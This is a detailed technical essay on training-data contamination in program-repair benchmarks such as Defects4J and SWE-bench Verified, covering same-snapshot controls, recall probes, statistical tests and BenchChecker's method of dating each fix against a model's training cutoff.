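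Both measures are also unreliable for repair tasks. A buggy file and its repaired version are nearly the same, so a model that has seen only the buggy one will score well on the repaired one. 5-gram accuracy can also miss memorised code, because a single unexpected line break makes otherwise identical code count as a mismatch.

Zhou and colleagues compared 83 software engineering benchmarks directly with StarCoder's training data. Software compared about 1.7 trillion pairs of items and flagged roughly 6,700 as possible duplicates. Human reviewers confirmed fewer than a third of these, so an automatic count can greatly overstate overlap. The average leak rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

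The average for program repair was 12.5%, but nearly all of that came from QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one faulty line each. The corpus contained all of QuixBugs because somebody had put a copy on GitHub. The average for the other eight repair benchmarks was about 1.5%. These rates again count only near-duplicates of whole items.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For repair tasks, they renamed more and more of the variables in the buggy code and measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They assumed that performance would fall abruptly if a model relied on memory and gradually if it understood the code. Sensitivity was 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5–0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. They took the lower sensitivity as a sign that models generalise from Defects4J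 rather than memorise it.

That is hard to reconcile with Ramos and colleagues, who found the clearest signs of memorisation on Defects4J. The two groups tested mostly different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that training on many copies of a text may make a model less sensitive to small changes in it. Low sensitivity would then result from heavy exposure. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail on renamed code because it never understood the problem. On this evidence, I wouldn't treat Defects4J as uncontaminated.

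### Why the results don't transfer to a closed model

Memorisation varies too much between models to assume that results for one apply to another. On the same Defects4J files, codegen-multi had a 5-gram accuracy of 82% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 44%, although the comparison is rough because the models split text into tokens differently. A closed model may be larger than either and have different training data, filters and numbers of duplicates. Ramos and colleagues also left out instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, but the models sold through APIs have usually had that training. Djiré and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested.

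A match in an open corpus is still a useful warning of possible leakage. Zhou and colleagues advise anyone testing a closed model to check the benchmark against the largest open corpus available, though they accept that this can't rule out leakage. Outsiders' only evidence about the closed model itself is the text it writes and public records of when each fix appeared.

### What a developer can check from inside

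A developer can search the real training data. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, many from scientific papers. It picked questions with distinctive answers and searched the full pretraining data for exact matches. It also searched for the images, which it had tried to filter out. Anthropic confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the data.

No outsider could have established this, but it showed only that e, the exposed share of the benchmark, was large, not how much exposure helped. To estimate the effect, Anthropic altered 100 of the items by hand so that the correct answers changed. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, as did two competitors' models, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation contributed little. The result counts against a large recall uplift, but if the altered questions were slightly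 easier, they could have hidden a small one.

MMMU-Pro, another benchmark of questions with images, had the same problem. Anthropic found a large fraction of its images in the training data, mostly through textbooks and homework sites. The same remedy wasn't available because few of the questions could be rewritten at equal difficulty, so the company left the benchmark's results out of the card.

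Anthropic says it removes benchmark material from its training data but still sees some signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Its discussion of these benchmarks doesn't include the number of fixes that remained in the training data. They would be difficult to count because a search for exact text misses a fix that later edits have changed, and a common two-line fix may match unrelated code.

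A developer could measure the uplift more directly by training two small models on the same data, one with the benchmark's fixes and one without, although the result might not hold for a much larger model. Publishing a list of the tasks found in the training data would take less work, and would let outsiders compare the model's resolve rate on those tasks with its rate on the others, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

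## Running every method on the same model version

Running every method in a comparison on the same model version gives them all the same exposure to the benchmark, even though outsiders can't measure how much of it was in a closed model's training data. This is the most common control for memorisation in program repair papers. A method here means a scaffold together with its prompts.

*Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025) illustrates how much the choice of model can matter. The paper introduced ReinFix, a repair agent that looks up related code in the project and similar past fixes in an outside collection. On 391 bugs from Defects4J, ReinFix with GPT-4o correctly fixed 146, which was 32 more than the published result of an earlier tool, ChatRepair. With GPT-3.5, which ChatRepair also used, ReinFix fixed 118, only 4 more than ChatRepair. Most of the 32-bug lead therefore came from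 the change of model. GPT-4o may be better at repair, or it may have memorised more of the fixes, and a comparison across models can't separate the two effects.

### What cancels and what doesn't

The formula for a single score, S = g + e·u, extends to the difference between a baseline A and a new method B:

S_B − S_A = (g_B − g_A) + (e_B·u_B − e_A·u_A)

If both methods run on the same snapshot, the model has seen the same tasks in training, so e_A and e_B are the same number, e:

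S_B − S_A = (g_B − g_A) + e·(u_B − u_A)

The first bracket is the difference the evaluator wants to know. The second term is an error that disappears only if the two methods have the same recall uplift or if e is zero. Using the same model doesn't guarantee equal uplift, because uplift depends on how a method prompts the model as well as on what the model has memorised.

In the invented example below, e is 0.6. The baseline has g = 0.30 and u = 0.20, so it scores 0.42. The new method has g = 0.35, a true advantage of 5 percentage points.

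| New method's uplift | New method's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, same as the baseline | 0.47 | 5 points |
| 0.30, because its prompts cue recall | 0.53 | 11 points |
| 0.10, because its prompts discourage recall | 0.41 | −1 point |

A prompt might lead the model to recall a memorised fix if it includes a file path, comment or test name that appeared next to that fix in the training data. A baseline that shows the model only the faulty function provides fewer of these cues.

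Some methods also add their own exposure. ReinFix searches 100,000 past fixes, sampled from a dataset of about a million. Its developers removed exact matches with the benchmarks, but a copy of a developer patch with one renamed variable would pass that filter. ReinFix could then retrieve the answer during the test, while a baseline on the same snapshot could not, so e would no longer cancel. Most retrieved fixes are probably legitimate precedents. For example, for a bug involving negative zero in the Closure JavaScript compiler, ReinFix found a similar correction in a number parser and adapted it.

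### How shared recall hides a real difference

A method that already solves a task every time can't gain anything from recall, so a better method has less room for uplift. Suppose that on each exposed task the model recalls a complete fix with probability r, whichever method is running, and otherwise solves the task at its usual rate g. The solve rate on exposed tasks is then r + (1 − r)·g, which makes the uplift r·(1 − g). If exposed tasks are as hard as the others, the measured gap becomes

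S_B − S_A = (1 − e·r)·(g_B − g_A)

With the same g values of 0.30 and 0.35, e = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the methods score 0.51 and 0.545, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.5 points. If r is 1, they score 0.72 and 0.74, and the gap shrinks to 2 points because the methods differ only on the 40% of tasks that the model hasn't seen.

A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance. For comparisons of pass/fail results, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two methods disagree. If b is the number of tasks that only the new method solves and c is the number that only the baseline solves, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c).

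On a benchmark of 500 tasks, suppose that without any exposure the new method would solve 60 tasks that the baseline fails, and the baseline would solve 35 that the new method fails. McNemar's statistic is then 6.6, and two equally good methods would differ at least this much only about 1% of the time. If the model recalls the fixes for 60% of the tasks, both methods pass those, and the disagreements fall to 24 and 14. The statistic drops to 2.6, which chance would produce about 10% of the time, so most researchers would report no significant difference. The test doesn't prevent the opposite error either, because a gap that arises only because memorisation helps one method more than the other can be highly significant.

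### Evidence on equal uplift

The best available data come from Wu, He and colleagues, who compared the ten top submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Six of these used Claude Sonnet 4 in different scaffolds. On the 174 tasks that BenchChecker hadn't flagged as probable training data, these six had resolve rates 7.3% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the full benchmark. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that contamination has a consistent effect across scaffolds that share a model.

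In their counts, the resolve rate is higher on flagged tasks than on clean ones by 8.3 points for the scaffold Refact and 12.8 points for OpenHands, with the other four scaffolds in between. This gap is the uplift plus any effect of difficulty. If difficulty affects every scaffold equally, uplift varies by up to 4.5 points, which would shift a comparison by about 3 points after multiplying by an e of 0.65. With only 174 clean tasks, chance could produce a spread this large.

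Equal uplift is therefore a reasonable but imprecise approximation for these six scaffolds. Their scores run from 70.4% to 76.8%, and two of them differ by only one task, so an error of even 1 point could change the ranking. The result also doesn't establish that uplift would be equal for another method whose prompts contain different cues.

Wu, He and colleagues report similar agreement on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, where the relative drops for scaffolds using the same model differ by at most 3.3 percentage points. This is much weaker evidence, because the clean subsets have only 58 to 71 tasks and the submissions solved few of them. If one of the OpenAI o1 submissions had solved one fewer of these tasks, its drop would have been 16% instead of 10%.

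### Pinning the model

An evaluator should request a fixed snapshot rather than a general product name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A team that used `chat-latest` to run its baseline in September and its new method in late October would have run them on different model versions.

Dated model names are becoming less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only `gpt-6-astra` under snapshots and aliases. Anthropic's older names contain dates, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, but `claude-fable-5-2` doesn't. For models without dated names, the exact name and the date of each run are the best identification an outsider can record.

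A model's behaviour may change even when its name stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in the way it encoded images for them, kept the same names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Text-only repair tasks were presumably unaffected. OpenAI has promised not to make changes that affect the output of pinned models, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that evidence of how well it keeps this promise is still missing.

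OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind a reply. A new fingerprint in the middle of an experiment shows that the configuration has changed, but the evaluator cannot go back to the old one. Alternating between methods task by task is therefore safer than finishing one method before starting the next, because an unnoticed change will then affect all of them about equally.

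### Rerunning the baselines

Copying a baseline's published score is cheaper than rerunning the baseline. The practice is common, and *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* followed it. But the published score may come from a different snapshot of the model, and it may not be repeatable. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code or data that looked usable. Only five of these could be rerun, and none fully reproduced the published results. In ten of the 18, the code didn't specify which dated version of the model to use.

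The differences can be large. One of the five papers reported that language models correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment 15 times with gpt-4-0613 and got between about 46% and 56%. They had to rebuild the software environment, and the original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so the model may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a new method that scored 65% would look worse than the published baseline but better than the rerun one.

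Rerunning a baseline on a different model can put it at a disadvantage, because its designers usually write its prompts for one model. The *Guidelines* cite evidence that a prompt format that works well on one model may not work well on another. A shared snapshot can therefore favour the new method if its developers tuned their own prompts on that snapshot but not the baseline's. It is fairer to put the same effort into tuning each method and to report the baseline's published score next to its rerun score.

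### Matching settings and budgets

Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, used to be the main setting to match across methods. Evaluators now have less control over it. OpenAI doesn't accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*. All methods run on such a model get the same sampling settings by default, but evaluators can't reduce the randomness. They still have to match reasoning effort, which users can adjust on GPT-6 Astra.

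Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical replies, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word and everything after it. Running each method several times is a better remedy. When Angermeir and colleagues ran one vulnerability detector 30 times with the same settings, the share of its warnings that were correct varied from 50% to 82%. With that much variation, a comparison based on one run per method could easily favour the wrong method.

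More attempts give a model more chances to recall a fix, as well as more chances to work one out. If a model reproduces a remembered fix in one attempt out of 50, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts and a 60% chance in 45. The tests then identify the attempt that worked. A method that makes more attempts can therefore have a larger uplift on the same model.

Where attempts are independent, evaluators can correct for unequal budgets with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. With n attempts in total, of which c passed,

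pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task with one pass in 45 attempts has a pass@25 of 25/45, or 56%, and an evaluator can compare that with another method's result from 25 attempts. The correction doesn't suit methods that feed each failure into the next prompt, because their attempts aren't independent. Those need equal limits from the start.

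### Planning for retirement

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun a baseline on it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. The Claude Sonnet 4 snapshot used in the six submissions above became unavailable in June 2026, and OpenAI will shut down o3 and the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December.

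A journal's reviewers can take longer than sixty days to respond, and may then ask for another baseline. An evaluator should check the retirement date before choosing a snapshot, run every plausible baseline early, and save the raw replies and patches, which may be the only evidence left if someone questions the result. The *Guidelines* ask researchers to publish at least the exact model name, the settings they configured and the date of the study.

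Sometimes a retired model is still available elsewhere. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies, and says it is preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. If none of these options works, the evaluator has to rerun every method on a newer snapshot. Copying old scores for some methods and rerunning only the others would bring back the difference in exposure that the control was meant to remove.

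### The control in practice: CausalRepair

*CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the makers of BenchChecker) centres its comparison on a shared model. Its method, also called CausalRepair, removes unrelated checks from the failing test and traces which lines of code influenced the failure. It gives the model only the trimmed test and those lines, asks for a patch, and returns any test failures for another try.

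ReinFix originally used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Wu, Chen and colleagues reran it on DeepSeek-V3, along with six other methods based on language models, so CausalRepair and ReinFix ran on the same model. They tested both methods, and the model on its own, on 483 Defects4J bugs that each need changes to only one function, and on Defects4J-Trans, which contains the same bugs in rewritten code. The table shows how many bugs each fixed correctly.

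| Method, on DeepSeek-V3 | Defects4J | Defects4J-Trans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | −24 |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | −36 |
| Bare model | 157 or 146 | 97 | −60 or −49 |

(The paper gives the bare model's total on Defects4J as 157 in its main results and 146 in a breakdown by type of bug.)

CausalRepair fixed 89 more bugs than ReinFix on the rewritten code. If both methods used the same version of DeepSeek-V3, this lead can't come from a model trained on more of the fixes. Wu, Chen and colleagues name the company that served the model, SiliconFlow, but give no dated version or run dates. A larger budget doesn't explain the lead either, since CausalRepair tried at most 25 patches per bug and ReinFix up to 45. Both methods also received the location of the bug, so neither could benefit from the model having memorised which file the developers had changed.

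Even when every method runs on the same model version, memorised data may help some methods more than others. CausalRepair's prompts include file paths and the project's own comments, which may match text in the model's training data. In the paper's main example, the failing test is called `testIndexOfLang294`, and the number appears to refer to the project's bug report. The bare model received less of this context, though there is no evidence that such cues helped.

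The drops on rewritten code suggest, if anything, the reverse. The bare model lost the most and CausalRepair the least, so the gaps between methods grew, as the ceiling effect predicts. With the Defects4J-Trans results as g and e·r set to 0.14, the formula predicts 316, 240 and 151 fixes on the original benchmark, close to the actual 313, 236 and 157 or 146. The fit doesn't prove that memory caused the drops, because rewritten code may just be harder to read, and a method that supplies better context may cope with it better.

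*CausalRepair* also compares methods on GPT-4o, but this comparison is less well controlled. CausalRepair fixed 297 bugs, while ReinFix's 254 is a published score that Wu, Chen and colleagues copied. OpenAI had released several GPT-4o snapshots, and neither paper gives the date of the one it used for these results. OpenAI will shut down the two remaining snapshots on 14 January 2027.

Developers often use the same control within a single method, by removing one component at a time. On GPT-4o, ReinFix fixed 146 of the 391 bugs with both of its searches and 85 with neither. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* presents such gains as independent of data leakage. They would be independent only if the searches didn't change how much memorisation helps. But when a version shows the model less code to reason about, the model also has less code to recognise from its training data.

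These comparisons don't validate absolute scores, because the term e·u remains in each method's score even when it cancels from the difference. In the invented example, the scores of 0.42 and 0.47 both include 12 points of recall. The same scores could come from a baseline that repairs nothing without recall (g = 0, u = 0.70) and a new method with a g of 0.05. CausalRepair's 289 fixes are 60% of the bugs in Defects4J-Trans, but running ReinFix on the same model gives no reason to expect CausalRepair to fix 60% of the bugs in a company's private code.

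## Asking the model what it remembers

Even when every method runs on the same model version, each score includes an unknown amount of recall. To find out whether a model has seen the tasks, an evaluator can use a recall probe, which is a prompt that asks for details of a task that are missing from the prompt. The probe needs only text, so it works on an API-only model.

A correct answer is evidence of exposure only if a model without exposure would be less likely to give it. Suppose a model answers correctly for 70% of the tasks it has seen and 50% of those it hasn't. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of exposure by 70/50, or 1.4, so an evaluator who thought exposure 80% likely should raise that to about 85%. If a model without exposure could hardly ever answer correctly, a single correct answer is nearly conclusive.

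### Asking for the patch outright

OpenAI automated this kind of questioning for its audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It had the task's identifier, issue, developer patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw such details out of the other model. It could vary the instructions and the question, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

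The clearest published example of recall is django-11099, a task about usernames that end with a line break. GPT-5 generated a prompt that contained only the task's identifier and a request for the issue and the developer patch word for word. Gemini 3 Flash returned a patch with the correct file, line numbers and both changed lines. The identifier contains no information about usernames, so the model can't have inferred the fix from the prompt.

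Some details help narrow down what Gemini had seen. Grosse proposed `\A` at the start of the pattern in the issue, but Gemini's patch keeps `^`, as the merged patch does. Gemini also reproduced a neighbouring error message that mentions "English letters". That message is worded differently in Django's later source code, so the recalled text matches the file from around the time of the fix. Gemini reproduced the issue less accurately, paraphrasing Grosse and replacing the suggested pattern with the merged one.

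None of this shows that a model saw the benchmark itself. The number in a Django task's identifier is its GitHub pull request number, as Django's ticket log confirms for django-11451. A model could therefore connect the number with the change without having seen SWE-bench, though that would still count as exposure.

OpenAI's other two examples are less convincing. For django-11451, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task identifier and part of the issue's title, about a needless database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right class and function and wrote the developers' new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact developer patch, but the condition is in the wrong place. A program can pass the username under another name, such as an email field, and the developers' check comes after the function looks for it there. GPT-5.2 put the check before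 that lookup, which would reject any login that relies on it.

For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word. The developer patch deletes those lines, so they were in the repository before the fix. GPT-5's question had also already described what the fix did. The quotation shows that Claude had memorised an old version of the file, which an agent can read during the benchmark anyway.

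OpenAI published no overall hit rate for any of the three models. It also didn't report how often the procedure produces a strong rating on tasks that a model can't have seen. This false-positive rate matters because GPT-5 knew the answers and had many chances to reveal them. Three models and 500 tasks make 1,500 conversations, so if the judges wrongly rated 1% of them strong, that would produce 15 false positives. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete word-for-word patch.

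### Asking for a file or a function

The file-naming and function-rewriting experiments by Liang and colleagues are simpler tests of recall that cover several sets of tasks. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 named a correct file when given only the project's name and the issue.

| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 69% | 63% |
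| Newer tasks from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 55% | 47% |

(These figures come from the charts in the latest version of the paper. Its abstract gives 53% as the best result outside SWE-bench, but one model reaches 56% in the chart.)

Memory of particular tasks could explain why o3 does worse on newer tasks from the same projects. But o3 also does worse on the rest of SWE-bench, which is about as old and as public as Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest that models have had more exposure to the Verified tasks because those tasks circulate more widely. Alternatively, OpenAI's reviewers may have made the file easier to infer when they removed vague issues from Verified. The newer tasks aren't a clean control either. Most postdate SWE-bench, but some models have later training cutoffs and may have been trained on those fixes too.

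A model can infer a lot from an issue alone. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-235B on Verified without access to the repository and with every file and module path in the issue masked. The model's first guess still recovered 57.86% of the edited files on average. The researchers inspected 50 of its successes and found that it had relied on well-known programming interfaces and distinctive error messages. Its success rate was 87.5% on the popular web library Requests but 33.3% on the less common pylint.

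Tamoyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's familiarity with the projects, and don't treat it as direct evidence that the model had memorised individual tasks. A model that knows a project could also infer the right file for a bug reported yesterday, so a correct file name is only weak evidence that it memorised any one task. A large gap in accuracy between comparable old and new tasks would be stronger evidence.

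On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's rewritten functions had a 34.9% overlap with the developers' code. This seems to be better evidence that the model remembers the fix, since a whole function is harder to infer, but a model could also reach a high overlap by remembering an old copy of the file that lacks the fix.

To check for this, Liang and colleagues subtracted the overlap with the faulty code. On Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the repaired code by at most about 6 percentage points. For OpenAI's models, the difference was generally under 2 points. On newer tasks, most models' output was closer to the faulty code. This reversal is more informative than the 34.9%, because a model that simply solves the issue should produce output closer to the repaired code on both old and new tasks.

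### Revealing the issue piece by piece

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, human experts questioned the model. They split each Verified issue into pieces, from broad to specific, then showed the model the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, adding more in each round. The model had no access to the code, the tests or the developer patch. After each round, the experts compared the model's reply with the reference material and looked for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. They then decided whether to reveal more or to stop and press for concrete evidence.

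For each model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. The model recalled part of the patch, its modified lines or test-specific information on more than 18% of them. Out of 500 tasks, that is more than 325 with clear evidence and more than 90 with the most specific kind.

The larger figure probably includes many tasks where the model inferred the answer rather than remembered it. It counts tasks where the model named only an affected file or symbol, or only the core logic of the fix. A model can sometimes infer these details from a prompt that doesn't state them. For example, a model told that Django's username check accepts a trailing line break can propose `\Z` because it knows how Python regular expressions work. Such inferences get easier as the model sees more of the issue, and each extra round gives it another chance to make them.

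Recall of patch or test details is better evidence, though a one-line fix may be easy to guess. The experts also knew the answers when they judged the replies, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Repeating the procedure on tasks newer than the models would be the most useful addition. The researchers had 110 such tasks, which they used to check a separate experiment with rewritten code. If experts found "recall" on 40% of those, the 65% would be much weaker evidence of memorisation.

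### Asking the same question five times

An evaluator can also look for signs of memorisation in how much a model's answers vary. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) starts from the fact that models normally choose each token partly at random, so two long answers should rarely match. If each token has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the chance that 100 in a row match is below 1%. Near-identical answers would therefore suggest memorisation.

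Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, applied this idea to nine tasks from Verified. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task in five separate sessions, 45 in all, with only the issue to work from. Song assumed that a remembered fix would come out the same every time, while reasoning would lead to varied patches. The contamination score is

C = 0.5·s + 0.3·(1 − d) + 0.2·(1 − σ)

where s is the patches' average textual similarity to the developer patch, d is their diversity, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarity. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

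| Task | Label before the test | Average tokens | Diversity | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspected recall | 154 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| django-11099 | Suspected recall | 256 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.956 |
| astropy-7606 | Faulty test | 473 | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.641 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 1,084 | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.529 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspected recall | 1,156 | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.509 |
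| xarray-3151 | Control | 1,424 | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.457 |
| django-10097 | Faulty test | 1,320 | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.429 |
| sklearn-14894 | Control | 1,164 | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty test | 1,246 | 0.557 | 0.093 | 0.368 |

On the first three tasks the model wrote a patch straight away, and on the other six it began with an analysis. Song reports that the score separates these two groups perfectly, which would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time. But Song formed the groups after seeing how the model behaved, so a good separation was already likely. With the labels assigned before the test, astropy-13236 scores below two of the unsuspected tasks, and the same statistical test gives 4.8%.

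The larger problem is that a model can repeat an answer without remembering it. Augustin's ticket *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, the source of the issue for django-11451, contains the existing function and the exact two lines that the developers later added. A model that copies those lines will produce the developers' patch in every session. Grosse's issue for django-11099 also names the module and gives nearly the whole pattern. An evaluator could check whether the five patches start the pattern with `^`, like the merged patch, or with `\A`, like the issue. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that changes as little as possible would also keep `^`.

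The three flagged tasks also have the shortest answers. Song set the temperature to 0, so only small hardware differences could make sessions diverge. If such a difference changed one token in 500, a 154-token answer would stay the same 73% of the time, and a 1,156-token answer only 10% of the time. At higher temperatures, predictable text also makes matches more likely. With a 99% chance per token instead of 95%, the chance of 100 matches in a row rises to 37%. A two-line fix leaves little room for variation, and *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) warns that this method can give false positives when answers have little room to vary, as in multiple-choice tests.

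Song's formula gives five identical patches 0.5 points whatever they contain, so they need a similarity of only 0.2 to reach the threshold. Eight of the nine tasks had at least that similarity, and would have reached the threshold if the model had produced the same patch five times. The flagged patches for astropy-7606 look little like the developers'. Song suggests that the model memorised a different solution, perhaps from a public discussion, but it could just as well have made the same mistake five times.

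The opposite assumption, that models always repeat what they have memorised, is doubtful too. Sela found that small models' answers could vary more than the method expects even after the models had memorised the material. Varied patches therefore don't show that a model hasn't memorised a task. To test whether repetition indicates recall, an evaluator would need tasks that are newer than the model and have short, obvious fixes. If the model repeats itself on those as well, repetition is not a sign of recall.

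### From exposure to an effect on the score

A recall probe provides evidence about e, the exposed share of the tasks, but it doesn't measure u, the recall uplift. A model may recall a patch after 15 turns of expert questioning but not when it works as a repair agent. The reverse can also happen, because an agent reads the whole issue and the surrounding code, which may contain cues that the probe left out.

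Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied exposure and its effect in more recent models. They built a benchmark from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. To test for exposure, they gave each model the first 40% of a hunk (a block of lines that the developers had changed) and had the model continue it. They ran the same test on other code from the same projects that predates each model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 19.2% of the benchmark hunks and 13.8% of the other code almost word for word. GPT-6 Astra did so for 1.7% of each.

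After pairing the results by project, Cuadron and Gupta found no model that recalled benchmark hunks clearly more often than other old code. The hits, including Opus 5.5's 19.2%, therefore point to general memorisation of public repositories rather than training on the benchmark's answers in particular.

These results also show why a miss is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the code. Old public code from these projects was probably in the training data, yet Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce about 86% of it. If an evaluator thought exposure was 80% likely before the probe, a miss would lower that estimate only to about 78%, even if the model never had a hit on unseen code. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimate would hardly change. Some models also decline to answer. Claude Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests to reproduce source code, so evaluators should count refusals separately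 from wrong answers.

Cuadron and Gupta looked for an effect on scores by comparing each model's success rate on the projects it had reproduced almost word for word with its success rate on the rest.

| Model | Projects reproduced | Difference in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 points | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 points | −4.6 to +21.9 |
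| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 points | −7.3 to +28.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 points | −24.4 to +10.5 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, and two are negative. But the intervals are wide enough that the data are also compatible with a 20-point advantage for Opus 5. Projects that a model has memorised may also be harder or easier than the others, which could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

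Even when Opus 5.5 could recite the developers' code, it usually wrote something else when it had to do the task. For 27 hunks that it had reproduced exactly in the probe, its solutions to the corresponding requests contained on average only 20% of the hunks' lines.

This may be less true of SWE-bench. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, an agent handles 20 requests in a row, builds on its own earlier code, and works from specifications that another model wrote, so it sees little of the text and code that surrounded the original fix. An agent on SWE-bench Verified gets the original issue and code, which are the cues most likely to trigger recall of a memorised patch.

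## Dating each fix against the training cutoff

A recall probe depends on what a model happens to reproduce. An open-source project's public history provides another kind of evidence, since it shows when the maintainers merged each fix and how long the fixed code survived. If a model's developer collected the project's code while it contained the fix, and trained the model on that code, the model was probably exposed to the fix.

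Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker on this reasoning. Stage I uses prompts to test whether the model's training data included the repository. Stage II checks, without querying the model, whether the developer patch was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. BenchChecker flags a task as contaminated if both are true, and the unflagged tasks form the clean subset. Like a recall probe, the method needs only text replies from the model.

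### Stage I: the repository

Stage I gives the model the beginning of a code snippet, samples many replies, and counts a hit if any of them continues with the exact next word. A hit is weak evidence of memorisation if any good model could guess the word, so BenchChecker only uses snippets that meet three criteria. The snippet must recur within the repository, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The target word must be rare in other repositories. It must also be hard to predict from the beginning of the snippet, which BenchChecker tests by measuring how badly a small model predicts it.

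In a test on StarCoder with the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, the procedure made no mistakes with all three requirements in place. Without the repetition requirement, it found only 43% of the repositories that were in the training data. Without the rarity requirement, it wrongly flagged 49% of those that weren't, and without the check for guessable words, it wrongly flagged 32%.

The hit count then goes into a binomial test. If P₀ is the chance of a hit in a repository the model has never seen, the probability of getting at least k hits from n snippets by guessing is

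p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

Suppose the model hits 5 of 20 snippets. If P₀ is 0.1, guessing would produce 2 hits on average, and 5 or more only 4.3% of the time, just below the usual 5% threshold. If P₀ is 0.2, guessing would produce 5 or more hits 37% of the time, so the result is not evidence of memorisation. Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. For closed models, they estimated P₀ from repositories newer than the model.

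The formula also assumes the snippets are independent, but snippets from one project resemble each other. A model that guesses one may therefore guess several, which would make the true p-value larger than the calculated one. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to hits on rare, hard-to-guess words, so its p-value is better treated as a score than as an exact probability.

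Copied code causes most of Stage I's false alarms. Of 580 repositories created after the reported cutoffs of three models, Stage I flagged 68 to 82 per model. Chance alone would give about 29 at the 5% threshold. One of these repositories combined several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

Stage I found every benchmark repository in the training data of every closed model, so whether a task counts as clean depends only on Stage II.

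### Stage II: the fix

Stage II compares the developer patch with the last version of the repository before the cutoff. It removes comments and formatting differences, then finds the part of the file that the patch changed. It lines up the two versions by their syntax and uses a small code model to score how similar they are. A block matches if it scores at least 0.7, and every block of the patch must match. For django-11099, the username task, Stage II would look for the two patterns ending in `\Z`. If both were still in Django's validators at the cutoff, it would flag the task.

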